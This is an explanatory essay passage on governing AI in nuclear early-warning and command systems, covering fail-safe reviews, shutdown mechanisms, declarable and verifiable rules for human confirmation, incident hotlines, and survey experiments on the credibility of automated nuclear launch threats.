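The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These comprehensive, independent, periodic reviews examine how well nuclear and related systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as intended and that people can test them adequately. She adds that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

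A review of this kind could find problems that a rule for one program would miss. Reviewers might discover, for example, that a radar classifier and an infrared classifier were trained on the same labels, or that an AI-written summary reaches officers who think a person wrote it. But leaders could ignore its findings. Before the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, and its superiors had refused to pay for one. Reviewers would need the authority to delay a system, or at least to make leaders explain why they had ignored a warning.

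Su and colleagues propose a wider set of measures in their October 2025 report. They want nuclear-armed states to identify which AI features they find destabilizing and how the risks differ between functions of nuclear command. Domestic regulators could set stricter standards for AI that might enter nuclear systems, as the European Union's AI Act does for riskier civilian uses. States that already cooperate on nuclear matters could develop common methods for assessing AI. Su and colleagues compare this to past cooperation on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code.

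At a 2024 summit in Seoul, major technology companies made a commitment that some have called a kill switch, for use if a model's risks become intolerable. Su and colleagues think a shutdown mechanism could also prevent unintended escalation in the nuclear field. This suggestion suits weapons better than warning systems. Switching off a faulty weapon usually makes it safer, but doing the same to warning software during a crisis could blind a government or make it suspect sabotage, unless an older program was ready to take over.

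*AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Today, November 2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are trying to develop detailed measures in a joint project. The network's *Firebreaks*, which describes the project, calls earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot". The partners plan to draw up a menu of specific policies, test them in tabletop exercises based on the American system, and then ask experts whether they would work in other nuclear-armed states.

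A firebreak here is a safeguard that stops an error from spreading through a system. Kimball wants automated firebreaks that would block any action leading to nuclear use unless a person had approved it, but these would act only at the end of the process. Firebreaks in the analysis would have to act earlier, for instance by holding back a fused warning if its missile count did not match the sensor data. The exercises could show whether this would also delay a true warning.

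### What a state can do, declare and let others check

A government could adopt all six rules without telling anyone, and its own officers would benefit even if no other country followed. It could also let an independent domestic body check that the rules are followed. The General Accounting Office published an audit of NORAD's computers in 1981, so a state can expose at least some faults of a secret warning system to public criticism. Kimball calls for independent audits of how nuclear forces use AI, and these audits could build on that example.

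Declaring a rule is harder because it reveals something about the system, and checking another state's declaration is harder still. The table gives a rough estimate of how far each rule could be declared and checked.

| Rule | What a state could declare | What another state could check |
|---|---|---|
| A person confirms classifications | Which officers must confirm a warning | Written procedures or a demonstration, but not conduct in a real alert |
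| One path without machine learning | That the path exists | Perhaps separate equipment, but hardly the code running on it |
| Raw data remain visible | Which command posts receive sensor data directly | A demonstration with old or invented data |
| Outputs carry source and uncertainty | The format of the labels | Sample outputs, but not whether the scores are accurate in service |
| No language model writes the assessment | The ban | Almost nothing |
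| Tests on replayed false alarms | The kinds of test and how often they take place | Test methods, and perhaps results on public cases |

Declarations would have some value even if nobody could verify them. Officers, auditors and legislators inside the country could cite a published rule when a programme departs from it. Su and colleagues recommend that each state declare how it uses AI in its nuclear forces, possibly followed by a declaration endorsed by the UN Security Council. They also note that Pakistan signed the REAIM blueprint, which contains the "informing" wording. At least one nuclear-armed state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty has therefore accepted more than a promise about the launch decision.

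Russia would be harder to persuade. In talks on conventional autonomous weapons, it has rejected discussion of "forms and degrees of human involvement", which rules for warning software would have to specify. Yet the head of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was currently impractical, and that the weapons needed "constant human attention". Russia might follow some of these rules while refusing to commit to them.

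### Why secret software resists inspection

Arms control treaties have usually limited weapons that inspectors could count and satellites could often see. Software cannot be counted or seen from space, which is why Lin thinks limits on it would be unverifiable. Machine learning adds to the difficulty because, as Lin explains, a trained model stores what it has learned in a vast number of parameters that people generally cannot turn into understandable rules. Even if a state handed over the complete model, inspectors could not tell from reading it whether it would mistake a research rocket for an attack.

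Inspectors could instead run the model on test cases. But to learn much, they would need realistic sensor data, which could reveal the faintest launch the satellites can detect. Repeated tests could also show a rival how to hide a real missile or imitate one. A state with a small arsenal would have particular reason to refuse such tests, because an enemy that could defeat its warning system might also be able to destroy most of its weapons.

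Software can also change after inspectors leave. A state needs months or years to build a missile silo, but engineers can replace a program in minutes. Inspectors could record a program file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters it. On a later visit, they could confirm that the file was unchanged, but not that the warning centre was using it or that there was no second program elsewhere.

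Rules about people present a further problem, because an inspector would have to know what officers do during an alert that may last six minutes and may not happen for years. A rehearsed demonstration would be weak evidence of that. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons. This applies even to a promise about the launch decision alone, so verification gives little reason to prefer that promise to one that also covers analysis, although the narrower promise has fewer parts to dispute.

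### What states could achieve without inspection

Shared definitions would at least let governments know what they were promising. They could start from the debate on conventional autonomous weapons. A 2024 UN report on that debate, cited by Su and colleagues, lists what people need to control a weapon, including enough information about the system and its surroundings, and the ability to exercise judgement, limit the weapon's tasks and interrupt it. For missile warning, two states could agree on more concrete rules, such as requiring a named officer to issue any report of an attack and to be able to see which sensors support it. They would not have to reveal how the sensors work.

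Notifications could prevent some false alarms. Norway told Russia about its research rocket in 1995, but the notice never reached the radar crew, so a useful agreement would cover both who sends a notice and how it reaches the people on duty. States could also notify each other when a fault has caused a visible alert. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, a quick message that bombers were starting their engines because of a computer error might have reassured Soviet officers, if they had believed it. Su and colleagues suggest hotlines for incidents involving AI, which they think could be especially useful for India and Pakistan. They cite the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 and a link for cyber incidents that followed a 2013 agreement.

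Exchanges of test practice might be the easiest to begin. Without exchanging any recordings, American and Russian engineers could discuss how they check a classifier on unfamiliar missiles or recognize simulated data. They could also build shared test cases from the alarms that both countries have already made public. Each side might discover a test it had failed to run, without learning how well the other's system performed. Each has a reason to want the other's tests to improve, because a false alarm in either country could kill people in the other. A government might still hold back its most useful methods if they also revealed how to fool a detector.

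Su and colleagues also look to agreements that limited dangerous behaviour instead of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 on avoiding incidents at sea, and in 1989 on preventing dangerous military activities. The comparison fits the behaviour of AI-guided ships and aircraft near nuclear forces better than the work inside a warning centre, because the other side can see a ship break the rules but cannot see a warning officer skip a check.

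Finding a suitable forum for talks is also a problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and meetings of its five recognized nuclear-weapon states leave out other nuclear-armed countries, and Su and colleagues do not think a new forum for AI and nuclear weapons is realistic at present. For now, they see the most promise in bilateral and multilateral talks on risk reduction, including in existing forums such as the REAIM summits. Kimball would like governments to regularly tell a standing group of experts which AI tools they use in nuclear command and which safeguards they have adopted. These reports could show how practices differ between states, but each state would decide what to leave out.

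### Reasons not to commit

Secrecy protects a warning system from attack and can also spare a government embarrassment. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) says that states stay silent about AI partly to keep an advantage over adversaries. It adds that states without nuclear weapons consider it a danger in itself that no one can easily check how far others have integrated AI. A government that cannot see its rival's system may assume the worst and speed up its own work.

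The fear of falling behind can therefore persist even if nobody is ahead. The Observer Research Foundation sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command soon, yet urges the country to avoid rigid doctrine because others are adopting AI quickly. Su and colleagues warn that worry about its ability to retaliate may lead a state to add more automation to its nuclear forces. The fear is a stronger argument against banning machine learning than against testing it. A country that gave up machine learning might detect missiles later than its rival. Testing the software on old false alarms would take some development time but make the system more reliable.

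A state might also want automation because it frightens an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz reported in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026) that automating nuclear launches could make nuclear threats more effective. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicidal. A computer would launch regardless of that danger unless someone programmed it to take the danger into account, so a leader who hands over the decision may seem more likely to go through with the threat.

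The evidence comes from three survey experiments in Britain, reported in *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026). Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, he keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the AI system is on.

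| Participants | Design | Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO acted | Support for acting despite the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 British adults, September 2023 | Each read one version | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 British adults, February 2024 | Each read one version, with milder wording | Higher with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant |
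| 117 members of the British Parliament, October 2024 | Each read both versions | About 39 per cent in both | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |

In the first experiment, 20 per cent of participants strongly opposed military action when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin kept control. Participants also put the chance of an accidental Russian launch more than 13 points higher with automation. The members of Parliament saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident.

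The results are less consistent than the August article suggests. Automation made the threat more believable to the public but not to the members of Parliament, whose views matter more to a government. Yet the members were less willing to defy an automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. The experiments did not test either explanation. The survey also covers only one country, and answers about an imagined crisis cannot show how ministers would act in a real one.

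Schwartz and Horowitz call automated launch extremely dangerous and do not recommend it. They did not test automated analysis that leaves the decision to a person. Their finding therefore gives some states a reason to reject the narrow promise about the launch decision, but much less reason to reject rules on how officers check a warning. Warning checks and launch decisions are still connected, because in the scenario the early-warning system triggers the launch. If it mistook a flock of birds for strike aircraft, the missile would launch without anyone first having to accept the warning.

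A leader would gain from such a system only by convincing opponents that it was switched on. Participants in the experiments could take this as given, but real intelligence agencies would struggle to confirm it, for the same reasons inspectors would struggle to confirm a promise of human control. Schwartz and Horowitz think that uncertainty could weaken the threat, but that opponents might still take it seriously if they saw any real chance that the system was on. A government might therefore get some of the benefit by bluffing, and a rival that took the bluff seriously might put its own forces on alert.
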